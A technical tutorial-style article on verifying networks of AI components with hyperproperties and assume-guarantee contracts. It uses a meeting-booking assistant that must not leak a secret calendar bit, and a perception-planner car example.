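# Hyperproperties and Contracts for Verifying Networks of AI Components

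## What a network of AI components is and what verifying it means

A network of AI components is a system of parts that exchange data, at least some of which were produced by machine learning. One part may be a neural network that labels camera images, another a language model that plans or writes messages, and another an ordinary program that the language model uses as a tool. Self-driving cars have this structure, and so do office assistants in which one language model hands tasks to another. Verifying such a network means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every possible run. This is a much stronger claim than a good record in trials, and for most systems of any size, nobody can establish it by examining the whole system at once. In compositional verification, engineers try to establish a limited claim about each component and derive the claim about the network from those.

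### The booking network

The running example is an assistant that arranges meetings using three components. The records agent R reads two bits from a calendar. The public bit P is 1 if the morning is free. The secret bit S is 1 if an existing appointment that day is sensitive, such as a medical visit. R passes a message X to a planner L, a language model, which chooses a slot O, where 1 means the morning and 0 means the afternoon. A messenger M sends O to an outside party, such as a client, whose reply may return to L and start another round. The requirement is that O may depend on P but not on S.

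The example is a simplified variant of one in *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021), where a digital circuit has a secret input, a public input and an output that an unprivileged user can read.

Suppose there is a single round with no reply, X is one bit, and M forwards L's choice unaltered. In the safe version of the network, R passes on only P. In the leaking version, R instead passes on a summary that answers the question "is the morning suitable?", and the answer is yes only when the morning is free and the day has no sensitive appointment. L is the same in both versions and offers the morning whenever X is 1.

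| P (morning free?) | S (sensitive?) | Safe network offers | Leaking network offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | afternoon | afternoon |
| 0 | 1 | afternoon | afternoon |
| 1 | 0 | morning | morning |
| 1 | 1 | morning | afternoon |

A client who knows that the morning is free but gets an afternoon offer from the leaking network can conclude that S is 1. An afternoon offer is acceptable by itself, so the fault shows only when someone compares the last two rows and sees that P is the same but S and O both differ. A requirement like this one, which applies to the whole set of runs and not to each run separately, is a hyperproperty.

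### Traces, components and composition

A trace records the values of all inputs and outputs over time in one run. In the single round above, a trace is four bits, (P, S, X, O), so there are sixteen conceivable traces. A component is the set of traces it can produce. Incer and colleagues likewise fix the set of all conceivable behaviours and treat a component as a subset of it. A requirement that one can judge run by run is also a subset, the set of allowed traces. A component K meets such a requirement T when K ⊆ T, that is, when every trace K can produce is allowed.

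R does not control O, so its set must include traces with either value of O. The safe R is therefore the set of all eight traces in which X = P. L is the set of all eight traces in which O = X. P and S can take any value in these traces because L never reads them.

Now connect the two. A run of the connected system has to be a possible run of R and also a possible run of L, so composition keeps the traces on which both agree and discards the rest. In set terms it is intersection, which is how Incer and colleagues compose the parts of their circuit. For the safe R and L, the traces with X = P and O = X are these four:

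(0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (1,0,1,1), (1,1,1,1).

With the leaking R, where X is 1 only if P = 1 and S = 0, the intersection is instead

(0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (1,0,1,1), (1,1,0,0).

The two calculations differ only in the last trace. L's own set is the same in both, so an examiner who studied only L could not tell the good network from the bad one.

Composition by intersection never adds traces, so it preserves requirements of the form K ⊆ T. If every trace of L is allowed, then every trace of any network containing L is allowed too. Composition does not preserve every hyperproperty.

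The number of input histories also grows once the client's replies come back to L. If each reply is one bit, the number doubles every round, reaching 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 after ten replies and more than four billion after thirty.

### Testing, proof and the size of the problem

Testing means choosing some runs and looking at what happens. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra granted that testing can be very effective at showing that bugs are present but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to develop a proof of correctness together with the program. The leaking network illustrates this limit of testing. A tester who tries the first three rows of the table sees exactly what the safe network would do. A tester who tries all four rows but judges each one separately as acceptable or not sees, in a sense, the same thing.

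For a network with only four input pairs, testing can amount to proof, since trying all four and comparing the results covers every case. This is impractical when the inputs are text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of a hundred tokens. No test suite covers a noticeable fraction of them, and a proof has to cover them all by reasoning about whole classes of inputs at once.

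Model checking is one way to automate such proofs. An engineer supplies a model of the system and a formal requirement, and a program searches all of the model's states, where a state is a snapshot of everything the system holds in memory at one moment (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009). If the requirement fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. Clarke reports that some people use model checking for this feature alone. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the real system only if the model is faithful. Sifakis observes that faithful models are fairly easy to extract from hardware designs but much harder to get for software.

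The main obstacle is the number of states. Clarke and colleagues note that n processes with m states each may have mⁿ joint states when they run together. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have up to 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ joint states. A checker that visited a billion of them per second would take about thirty trillion years. Checkers that store every state explicitly can handle about a million states.

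Systems with 10³⁰ states can sometimes be checked. Symbolic model checkers, which store compact formulas for large sets of states instead of listing them, handled some systems with more than 10²⁰ states by around 1990, and later refinements pushed the count past 10¹²⁰. This works when the design is regular enough for the formulas to stay small, as many circuits and protocols are. In the worst case, the explosion in states is unavoidable unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false. Any plan to check a whole network at once therefore assumes that the network is regular enough, which is unlikely if it contains a large neural model.

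*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. The plan verifiers in these studies handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while agents that write software or browse the web may take 50 to more than 500. Verification is harder still when several agents interact. For one agent, the computation needed to check standard temporal requirements grows polynomially with the size of the agent's model. For several agents in combination, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient algorithm is known for problems in that class. No algorithm can determine in general what a group of agents could jointly force to happen when each remembers the whole history but cannot observe the others' internal state. Dantas and colleagues think this last case is the realistic one for language-model agents.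 The two multi-agent studies in their review avoid the problem by treating the whole system as a single sequential machine.

Checking ten components of 1,000 states separately means visiting 10,000 states, compared with 10³⁰ for the whole system. But each separate check needs an assumption about what the other nine components will do, and someone has to find these assumptions and show that they hold. Sifakis wrote in 2009 that computing suitable assumptions can take as much work as checking the whole system, and he expected any fully general compositional theory to be intractable and "of theoretical interest only". He recommended looking for results about particular classes of properties and systems. Information flow, the subject of the booking requirement, is one such class, and much of the later work seems consistent with his advice.

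### What changes when components are learned

Most of the theory so far was developed when people wrote the components by hand. A hand-written sorting routine comes with a description of what it should do, so somebody can write down T and ask whether K ⊆ T. A language model's behaviour comes from its training data, and no document settles which of its outputs count as correct. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that learned components strain several assumptions of software engineering together: explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution and correctness that a third party can check. A benchmark score does not make up for the missing specification. They point out that a model can do very well on its benchmark inside a system that misbehaves, because information and uncertainty get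 lost at the boundaries between parts. For example, L could have a perfect benchmark score even though the booking network leaks.

A language model could write the missing specification, but it may get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on a benchmark where models translated plain English into a formal planning language, about 96% of the translations were grammatically valid, but only between 24.8% and 34.2% had the right meaning. They give this figure their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single benchmark. The errors are still worrying, because a verifier that works perfectly on the wrong formula gives false assurance.

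A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs. The cautious way to represent this with traces is to include every possible output in the component's set. One of the studies in the survey does this by treating the model as a non-deterministic oracle, which may return any answer. L's set then contains nearly everything, so the only requirements that can still be verified are those the rest of the network guarantees. In the booking network, for example, if X carries only P and L has no other route to the calendar, L has no information about S to reveal, however erratically it picks slots. Two offers may still differ by chance and not because of S, so a fair comparison of runs must record the random draw as another input and hold it fixed.

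The alternative is to keep the probabilities. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, models a system as a distribution over traces. The probability that the system meets a requirement is the total probability of the traces that meet it. If L picks an unavailable slot in 2 runs out of 100, the network meets "offer only free slots" with probability 0.98. This suits sampled outputs, but the framework checks each trace separately, so the leaking network would meet "offer the morning only if it is free" with probability 1.

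Learned components are also replaced often. When a provider puts a newer model behind L, the set of traces changes, and a proof about the old L doesn't carry over to the new one. This is perhaps the best practical reason for verifying a network by parts. Each component gets a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds when the assumption does. If the new L meets the same contract as the old one, the argument about the network still holds, and the engineers need new evidence only for L. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts for neural networks on the grounds that such networks are inherently unpredictable, and gave an example from self-driving cars. Zheng and colleagues add that contracts should have versions and change along with the model,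 its training data and its conditions of use. Their paper is a research agenda, so how well this works at scale remains to be seen.

### The order of the work

Dantas and colleagues divide the field into specification, verification and enforcement. For a network it helps to cut a little finer, and the booking network would go through these steps:

1. **Requirement.** The engineers turn "O may depend on P and not on S" into a formula, including any exceptions they are willing to make.
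2. **Contracts.** They write an assumption and a guarantee for each of R, L and M, for example that R's message depends on P alone.
3. **Combination check.** They check that the three contracts together imply the requirement, with the client's replies to L taken into account.
4. **Evidence.** They show that each component meets its contract, by proof where they can and by statistical testing where they cannot, as will often be the case for L.
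5. **Run-time enforcement.** Where the evidence is too weak, they put a monitor in the running system, a program that raises an alarm or blocks an offer before M sends it.
6. **Final claim.** They write down what now holds of the network, under which assumptions, and for which version of each component.

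## Writing the system requirement: properties of one run and of many runs

The first step in verifying the booking network is to turn "O may depend on P but not on S" into a formula. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) divided securing a system into four stages: find out what its users need, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They pointed out that only the proof is purely mathematical. In the second stage, it is easy to mistakenly write a requirement about single runs when the need concerns how several runs compare.

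### One run or many

A trace property is a requirement of the kind already described, M ⊆ T, where M is the system's set of traces. One example is "Offer the morning only if it is free", which rules out the four traces with P = 0 and O = 1 and allows the other twelve. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives another example that would suit many language-model agents: the system may not write to the network after reading from a file.

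A hyperproperty is a set H whose members are themselves sets of traces, and M meets it when M ∈ H. In effect, H is a list of the acceptable systems. For the booking requirement, the list is

N = {M : for all traces t and t′ in M, if P is the same in t and t′, then O is the same in t and t′}.

The safe network is in N. The leaking network is not, because its traces (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,0) agree on P and differ on O.

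Hyperproperties can express far more than trace properties. A trace property is a set of traces, so if there are 16 possible traces, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 trace properties. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ hyperproperties. Each trace property T corresponds to the hyperproperty containing all subsets of T, which Clarkson and Schneider call the lift of T.

No trace property T can replace N. Suppose one could, so that M ⊆ T held for exactly those networks whose offers do not depend on S. If R always sends 1, L always offers the morning. The offers of this network do not depend on S, so T must contain its four traces. For the same reason, T must contain the four traces of a network that always offers the afternoon. Together, these are all eight traces with X = O. They include the four traces of the leaking network, so that network also meets T, which contradicts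 the assumption.

An engineer could instead use a stricter trace property, such as O = P. This excludes the leaking network, but it also excludes the harmless network that always offers the afternoon. It can also fail to protect S, as Incer and colleagues show with a component that has only two runs, one with P = S = O = 1 and one with P = S = O = 0. Both runs satisfy O = P, yet anyone who sees O learns S. N does not exclude this component either, because it compares only runs with the same P, and these two runs have different values of P. Here P itself reveals S. A requirement like N relies on the assumption that the secret can vary while the public input stays the same. If sensitive appointments always fell on days with a free morning, the engineers would have to treat P as secret too.

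One can test whether a requirement is a trace property by removing some runs from a system that meets it, and by pooling the runs of two systems that meet it. A trace property still holds after either operation, because every run in the resulting system was already allowed. N still holds after removal but can fail after pooling: the always-morning and always-afternoon networks are both in N, but a network that can behave like either of them is not. "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second", another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, can fail after removal, since the removed runs may be the fast ones. If the limit instead applies to the mean within each run, the requirement is a trace property. The converse of the test is also true: if some system meets a requirement, and the requirement still holds after removing runs and after pooling the runs of any number of systems,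 it is a trace property.

### How much evidence a violation needs

Clarkson and Schneider also classify hyperproperties by what it takes to refute them. They start from an older distinction between two kinds of trace property. A safety property forbids a bad event that shows up within a finite part of a run and nothing later can repair, such as offering a morning that is already taken. A liveness property requires something good that remains possible whatever has happened so far in the run, such as an eventual offer for every request.

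For hypersafety, the bad event is a finite set of finite traces, and any system that can produce all of them violates the requirement, whatever else it can do. If k traces are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is k-safety. N is 2-safety, since two transcripts with the same P and different offers refute it. Some requirements need more traces. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares that together reconstruct it. The requirement that the system never outputs all k shares across its runs is k-safety. A single requirement covering every possible k is still hypersafety, but no fixed number of runs is always enough to refute it.

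A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if every finite set of finite traces could belong to some system that meets it, so no finite amount of testing can refute it. The limit on mean response time is an example. However many slow responses a tester has recorded, the system might have enough fast runs to bring the mean under the limit.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety requirement A and a hyperliveness requirement B. Let A be the set of systems for which each finite observation could also come from some system in H. Let B be the set of systems that are in H or outside A. Every system in H is in both sets, and any system in both sets must be in H, so their intersection is H.

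- A is hypersafety. A system outside A has some finite observation that fits no member of H, and every other system with that observation is outside A as well.
- B is hyperliveness. If a finite observation fits some member of H, that member is in B. If it fits none, every system that has it is outside A and therefore in B.

The theorem is useful because it separates requirements that tests can refute from those they cannot. Clarkson and Schneider mention a medical information system that must keep patients' records confidential and eventually notify patients when someone looks at their records. A tester could catch a breach of confidentiality by comparing two runs, at least if confidentiality means something like N. Showing that the notifications always arrive takes an argument about how the system works.

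### Writing requirements in HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a formal language for hyperproperties built on linear-time temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for trace properties. An LTL formula describes one run and combines statements that are true or false at each step. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ that it holds now or at some later step, and X φ that it holds at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds until then. If O means "L offers the morning" and P means "the morning is free", the rule about free mornings is G (O → P).

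HyperLTL adds quantifiers at the front of a formula. ∀π means "for every trace π of the system" and ∃π means "for some trace π". Each statement is labeled with a trace, so O_π is true when L offers the morning in π. The traces advance together, so the formula compares step 1 of one with step 1 of the other, and so on.

The form closest to N is observational determinism. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it in a compact way that carries over to the booking network:

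∀π. ∀π′. (P_π ↔ P_π′) → G (O_π ↔ O_π′)

In words, any two runs that start with the same public input produce the same offers throughout, so the network looks deterministic to an outsider who knows P.

Noninterference in Goguen and Meseguer's original sense compares a run with an edited version of itself. Take any sequence of commands from all users, delete those that came from one group, and run the rest. If a second group of users sees the same output either way, for every sequence, then the first group does not interfere with the second. The definition assumes a deterministic machine, in which each sequence of commands has only one outcome. Clarkson and colleagues express a close relative called noninference, which replaces the secret inputs with a dummy value. With S = 0 as the dummy value, it becomes

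∀π. ∃π′. G (¬S_π′ ∧ (P_π ↔ P_π′) ∧ (O_π ↔ O_π′))

Every run must look the same from outside as some run without a sensitive appointment. The leaking network fails this requirement because no run without a sensitive appointment looks the same as its run with P = 1, S = 1 and an afternoon offer.

Noninference has a gap when the system makes random choices. Suppose that on free mornings the network offers either slot if S = 0, but only the morning if S = 1. Every run with S = 1 has a lookalike with S = 0, so noninference holds. Yet a client who gets an afternoon offer can infer that there is no sensitive appointment. Generalized noninterference closes the gap:

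∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((S_π ↔ S_π″) ∧ (P_π′ ↔ P_π″) ∧ (O_π′ ↔ O_π″))

For any two runs, there must be a run that combines the secret from the first with everything the outsider sees in the second. Here no run combines S = 1 with an afternoon offer on a free morning, so the network fails the requirement.

Generalized noninterference tolerates random behaviour, but it has two drawbacks that observational determinism does not. It requires certain runs to exist, so it can stop holding when an engineer removes runs, which matters later when engineers replace components with more specific ones. It is also harder to check, because each switch between ∀ and ∃ adds an exponential to the complexity.

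### Exceptions for facts that may come out

Some systems must reveal something about a secret to work, as a password checker must reveal whether the password was correct. Clarkson and colleagues handle this release, called declassification, by adding the released fact to the premise. Two runs must then look alike to the outsider if they have the same public input and agree on whether the password was correct.

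Suppose the calendar's owner decides that clients may learn whether a morning is suitable. Let D be 1 when P = 1 and S = 0. The requirement becomes

∀π. ∀π′. ((P_π ↔ P_π′) ∧ (D_π ↔ D_π′)) → G (O_π ↔ O_π′)

The leaking network meets this requirement, because its offer always equals D. When the morning is free, D is the opposite of S, so by allowing this exception the owner has agreed to reveal the whole secret on every such day. Before approving an exception, someone should work out what the released fact reveals to a person who already knows the public inputs.

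The alternative is to exempt a component from the rules. Security engineers used to call such a component a trusted process. Goguen and Meseguer thought the practice needlessly dangerous and wanted a precise policy for each such component. Their advice seems even better for language models. If the engineers declared L trusted, L could put any information it had into an offer, whereas the formula above at least limits the release to D.

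A requirement can also limit how much of a secret leaks without specifying which part. For a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to have any of its values, Clarkson and colleagues bound the leak at n bits by requiring that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public input all look different from one another. With n = 0, no two such runs may differ, which is observational determinism again. With n = 1, no three such runs may all differ. A single round of the booking network has only two possible offers, so every version passes, including the one that leaks, and the one-bit limit gives a one-bit secret no protection.

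### Requirements for learned components

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns single runs. In local robustness, the engineer fixes one input x, such as a picture of a stop sign, and requires the network to give the same label to every input within a small distance δ of x. The right label for x is known in advance, so one execution is enough to expose a violation, which makes local robustness a trace property. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that such requirements cover only small regions around known inputs, while a network in use will very likely receive inputs far from all of them.

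Global robustness covers every input. Its simplest version requires any two inputs within δ of each other to receive the same label. This is a hyperproperty because there is no fixed input with a known label, so checking it requires comparing two executions. This version forces the network to give every input the same label, since a series of steps smaller than δ connects any two pictures. Boetius and Leue describe two repairs. One allows the network's scores to change by a small amount ε between nearby inputs. The other gives the network an extra label meaning "not robust here", which it can use near the boundary between two classes. Lipschitz continuity is a related requirement that the outputs for two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs.

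Monotonicity also relates pairs of runs. For example, a model's predicted stopping distance should not fall when the speed rises and everything else stays the same. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity constrains only the input that rises and leaves the others free, so it is much too strong if read literally. If two cases have the same speed, the inequality applies in both directions, so the predictions must be equal even if one road is dry and the other icy.

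Dependency fairness requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same classification. This has the same form as the booking requirement, with the attribute in place of S and the classification in place of O. Boetius and Leue consider dependency fairness too simplistic a definition of fairness, because a developer can meet it by withholding the attribute from the network. The other inputs may still reveal the attribute, just as P revealed S in the two-run component above. In the booking network, withholding S from L is sufficient if P does not reveal S, because the aim is only to keep S from the client.

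### Probabilities and strategies

Generalized noninterference restricts only which offers are possible. Suppose that when the morning is free, the network offers it with probability 0.9 if S = 0 and 0.6 if S = 1, and otherwise offers the afternoon. Both offers are possible for either value of S, so the requirement holds. But a client who initially considers the two values of S equally likely and then gets an afternoon offer should raise the probability of S = 1 from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8.

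To rule this out, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, designed a logic that compares probabilities. Its quantifiers range over the states from which a system can start, and its formulas can set the probability of an event from one state equal to its probability from another. Writing Pr for probability, the booking requirement is

∀σ. ∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′ ∧ (P_σ ↔ P_σ′)) → Pr(F O_σ) = Pr(F O_σ′)

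where init marks the starting states. The network above fails, since 0.9 is not equal to 0.6.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate the problem with two threads, which are parts of a program that run concurrently. One thread counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets a public variable to 2. The other sets the variable to 1. At each step, a scheduler picks one of them with equal probability. The first thread needs 2h + 2 steps, and the variable ends up as 1 only if the first thread finishes before the second one runs. This happens with probability 1/4 when h = 0 and 1/4,096 when h = 5. Both final values are possible for every h, but someone who watches many runs can estimate h from how often each value occurs.

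The table compares five versions of the booking network. All of them offer the afternoon when the morning is taken.

| Offer when the morning is free | Observational determinism | Noninference | Generalized noninterference | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the morning | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Morning if S = 0, afternoon if S = 1 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Either slot if S = 0, only the morning if S = 1 | fails | holds | fails | fails |
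| Morning with probability 0.9 if S = 0, 0.6 if S = 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Morning with probability 0.5, whatever S is | fails | holds | holds | holds |

HyperPCTL cannot express conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a morning offer given that the client has already refused two others. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) introduces a logic that can. No algorithm can check all of its formulas, but a restricted fragment can be checked in polynomial time. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) presents a logic for systems that involve deliberate choices as well as chance, and again no algorithm can check all of its formulas.

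Deliberate choices raise a further problem, because a run may be possible even though nobody could bring it about on purpose. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*, describe a scheduler that assigns each incoming secret to one of two subprograms. In the booking example, the scheduler would be a dispatcher that must choose between two copies of L before R reads the calendar. One copy leaks when S = 1 and the other when S = 0. Generalized noninterference holds, because for every sequence of secrets there is a run in which the dispatcher happens to choose the copy that does not leak each time. A real dispatcher must choose without access to S, so it cannot avoid the leak.

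Beutner and Finkbeiner's logic, HyperATL*, has a quantifier for what agents can achieve. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π means that the agents in A have a strategy such that every run π that can result from it satisfies the rest of the formula. Their stricter requirement becomes

∀π. ⟨⟨dispatcher⟩⟩π′. G (O_π ↔ O_π′)

For every run π, the dispatcher must have a strategy that reproduces the offers in π whatever secrets arrive. A strategy can use only what has happened so far, so the network with two faulty copies fails. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) presents a later extension that also covers comparisons of what different groups can achieve, such as whether one coalition can reach a goal sooner than another.

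### How a specification goes wrong

All these formulas depend on what O records. In the example O is one bit, but a real offer is text. "The afternoon would suit us" and "The afternoon would suit us, as there is a hospital visit in the morning" both count as O = 0. If L adds the explanation only when S = 1, the network can satisfy every formula above and still reveal the secret to the client. Defining O as the full text rules out this leak, but then any difference in wording between two runs counts as a violation. A reasonable compromise might be to have M send only fixed sentences, one for each slot, so that the text carries no more information than the bit.

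A formula can also be trivially true because its premise is too hard to meet. Suppose the engineers want to allow for the client's replies and require that two runs with the same public inputs *throughout* have the same offers throughout. Suppose also that their model includes a client who accepts mornings and refuses afternoons. When the network leaks S in the first round, the two runs have different offers, so the client replies differently. The public inputs are then no longer the same throughout, and the formula doesn't apply to this pair. The leak has made the premise false. It is better to require that the offers agree for as long as the public inputs have agreed. With C for the reply that L reads at the start of a round, this is

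∀π. ∀π′. (O_π ↔ O_π′) W ¬((P_π ↔ P_π′) ∧ (C_π ↔ C_π′))

where φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never holds.

Other specifications are too strict about randomness. Observational determinism fails for almost any language model that samples its output, including the harmless coin-flipper in the last row of the table. Holding the random draw fixed, the remedy mentioned earlier, is still stricter than necessary. Suppose L flips a fair coin that the client never sees and offers the morning exactly when the coin differs from S. The client gets each offer half the time whatever S is, and so learns nothing about S. But with the coin held fixed, the offer changes whenever S does, so the comparison fails. Encryption with a random one-time key hides a message in the same way.

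Relaxing the requirement also has risks. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a program that outputs either a secret h, or 0, or 1. They suggest that the program might be acceptable if its choices make both outputs equally likely, but not if an adversary can influence those choices. If h is one bit, even an unbiased choice among the three options is a problem, because the output equals h two times out of three. The program satisfies generalized noninterference in all of these cases. The probabilistic requirement therefore seems the right default for a component like L, although it is harder to establish.

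Timing can make observational determinism miss a real leak or report a false one. Clarkson and colleagues give the program "while h > 0, subtract 1 from h", which never changes any public variable. It meets observational determinism, but anyone who times it can estimate h. The booking network would have the same flaw if R took longer to write its message on days with a sensitive appointment. To catch this, the engineers would need to include the time of each offer in what the outsider observes. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe the opposite case, a program that repeatedly flips a public bit and takes one extra internal step to do so for some secret inputs. It fails observational determinism because HyperLTL compares the runs step by step, even if no real observer could notice the delay. They add a scheduler that can pause either run, and ask whether it has a strategy for lining up the outputs.

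Silence is an extreme case of timing, since if M sends nothing when S = 1, the client learns S from the missing message. Many definitions of noninterference don't cover this leak because they compare outputs only for runs that finish. Clarkson and Schneider also define a version that forbids one run from finishing while the other hangs, and they show that it is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. A tester who has waited an hour for an offer cannot be sure that it will never come, but a deadline makes the requirement testable. If M must send an offer within a minute of each request, two runs with the same public inputs are enough to show a violation when one has an offer and the other has a minute of silence.

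## Writing assume-guarantee contracts for the components

The next step is to write an assume-guarantee contract (A, G) for each component, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A sensor's datasheet has the same form, since the maker promises a certain accuracy between, say, −20 and 50 °C and nothing outside that range.

*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of contracts to the conditions that Floyd and Hoare attached to the start and end of a program. Meyer introduced the word "contract" in his work on the Eiffel programming language, and Benveniste and others later extended contracts from software to systems of any kind. According to *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020), the algebra of contracts comes from Negulescu, who developed it for concurrent programs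 under the name "process spaces".

### When a component meets its contract

In the basic theory, A and G are trace properties. A component K implements the contract when K ∩ A ⊆ G, that is, when every trace K can produce in an environment that meets A also satisfies G.

Take the rule "offer the morning only if it is free". L reads only the message X, so it cannot guarantee this rule alone. Its contract could be:

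- A: X = 1 only if P = 1.
- G: O = 1 only if P = 1.

L copies X to O, so G holds whenever A does. Without the assumption, L can produce the trace (0,0,1,1), in which it offers a morning that is taken.

The condition K ∩ A ⊆ G is equivalent to K ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces outside A. Replacing G by G ∪ ¬A, which is called saturation, therefore does not change which components pass. In the example, G contains 12 of the 16 traces, and the saturated guarantee contains 14, excluding only the two in which L offers a taken morning although X was 0. Saturation is useful because it makes two contracts identical if they accept the same environments and the same components.

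R's contract needs no assumption and guarantees that X = 1 only if P = 1. Together, the two contracts prove the rule about free mornings, even for the leaking network, because its R also sends 1 only on free mornings. Protecting S requires hypercontracts, which use hyperproperties to describe environments and implementations.

### Calculating with contracts

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives formulas for the main operations on contracts. In the table, C = (A, G), C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) are saturated contracts.

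| Operation | What it answers | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, C₁ ≤ C₂ | Can C₁ take the place of C₂? | A₂ ⊆ A₁ | G₁ ⊆ G₂ |
| Composition, C₁ ∥ C₂ | What does the connected pair guarantee? | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Quotient, C / C₁ | What must the missing component do? | A ∩ G₁ | (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁) |
| Merging, C₁ • C₂ | What if one component has two contracts? | A₁ ∩ A₂ | (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂) |

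**Refinement.** C₁ refines C₂ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so any component that implements C₁ also implements C₂. The comparison must use saturated guarantees. Suppose an old camera module guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m when visibility is at least 50 m. A new module guarantees the same, and also guarantees an error of at most 0.8 m when visibility is between 30 and 50 m. The new contract refines the old one even though it allows an error of 0.7 m, because it allows that error only in conditions where the old contract guaranteed nothing. Comparing the saturated guarantees shows this.

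**Composition.** The guarantee is simply that both components keep their promises. The assumption is less obvious, and it follows from a principle that Incer and colleagues credit to Abadi and Lamport. The composed contract must accept an environment E only if E together with any implementation of C₁ is an acceptable environment for C₂, and the other way round. An implementation of C₁ can be any subset of G₁, so the first condition amounts to E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂, and the second to E ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁. The largest set that satisfies both is

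(A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂).

For saturated contracts, this expands to the formula in the table, which requires the environment to satisfy both assumptions except on traces where a component has already broken its own guarantee. C₁ can also help to satisfy A₂, which leaves less for the environment to satisfy.

If C₁ ∥ C₂ refines the system contract, any implementation of C₁ connected to any implementation of C₂ meets the system contract. Composition preserves refinement, so replacing C₁ with a refinement of it can only strengthen the result. Engineers who put a new language model behind L therefore need new evidence only for L.

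The **quotient** is the least demanding contract for a missing component that still makes the system contract hold. The missing component may rely on the system's assumption A and the existing part's guarantee G₁. It must ensure the system guarantee G and the existing part's assumption A₁.

**Merging** combines several contracts for a single component. Different teams might write one contract for L about free slots and another about answering within a minute. The merged contract requires L to keep both promises when both assumptions hold.

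### A worked example

Consider a car with a perception module and a planner. Let v be the visibility, e the error in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, and g the gap the car keeps, all in metres.

- Perception assumes v ≥ 50 and guarantees e ≤ 0.5.
- The planner assumes e ≤ 1 and guarantees g ≥ 2.

The saturated guarantees are "v < 50 or e ≤ 0.5" and "e > 1 or g ≥ 2", and the composed contract guarantees both. By the formula, its assumption is

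v ≥ 50, or (e ≤ 1 and g < 2).

The second alternative covers only traces on which the planner violates its guarantee. Dropping it makes the assumption stricter and the contract therefore weaker, which is safe. When v ≥ 50, the guarantees imply e ≤ 0.5 and therefore g ≥ 2. The system contract is then "assume v ≥ 50, guarantee g ≥ 2", and e no longer appears in it. The planner can tolerate an error of up to 1 metre, which leaves a margin of half a metre.

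Now suppose perception guarantees only e ≤ 1.5. The composed assumption becomes

(v ≥ 50, and either e ≤ 1 or e > 1.5), or (e ≤ 1 and g < 2).

The planner can work in good visibility only if something outside the pair keeps e from falling between 1 and 1.5. But e is an output of the perception module, and the outside world controls only v. No condition on v rules out an error of 1.2 m, so the two contracts are incompatible.

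A more detailed contract might have let the two modules work together. Suppose perception guarantees e ≤ 2.5 − v/50 for visibility v between 50 and 100 m. The largest allowed error is still 1.5 m, at v = 50, but the bound drops to 1 m at v = 75. The two modules then work together under the assumption that 75 ≤ v ≤ 100.

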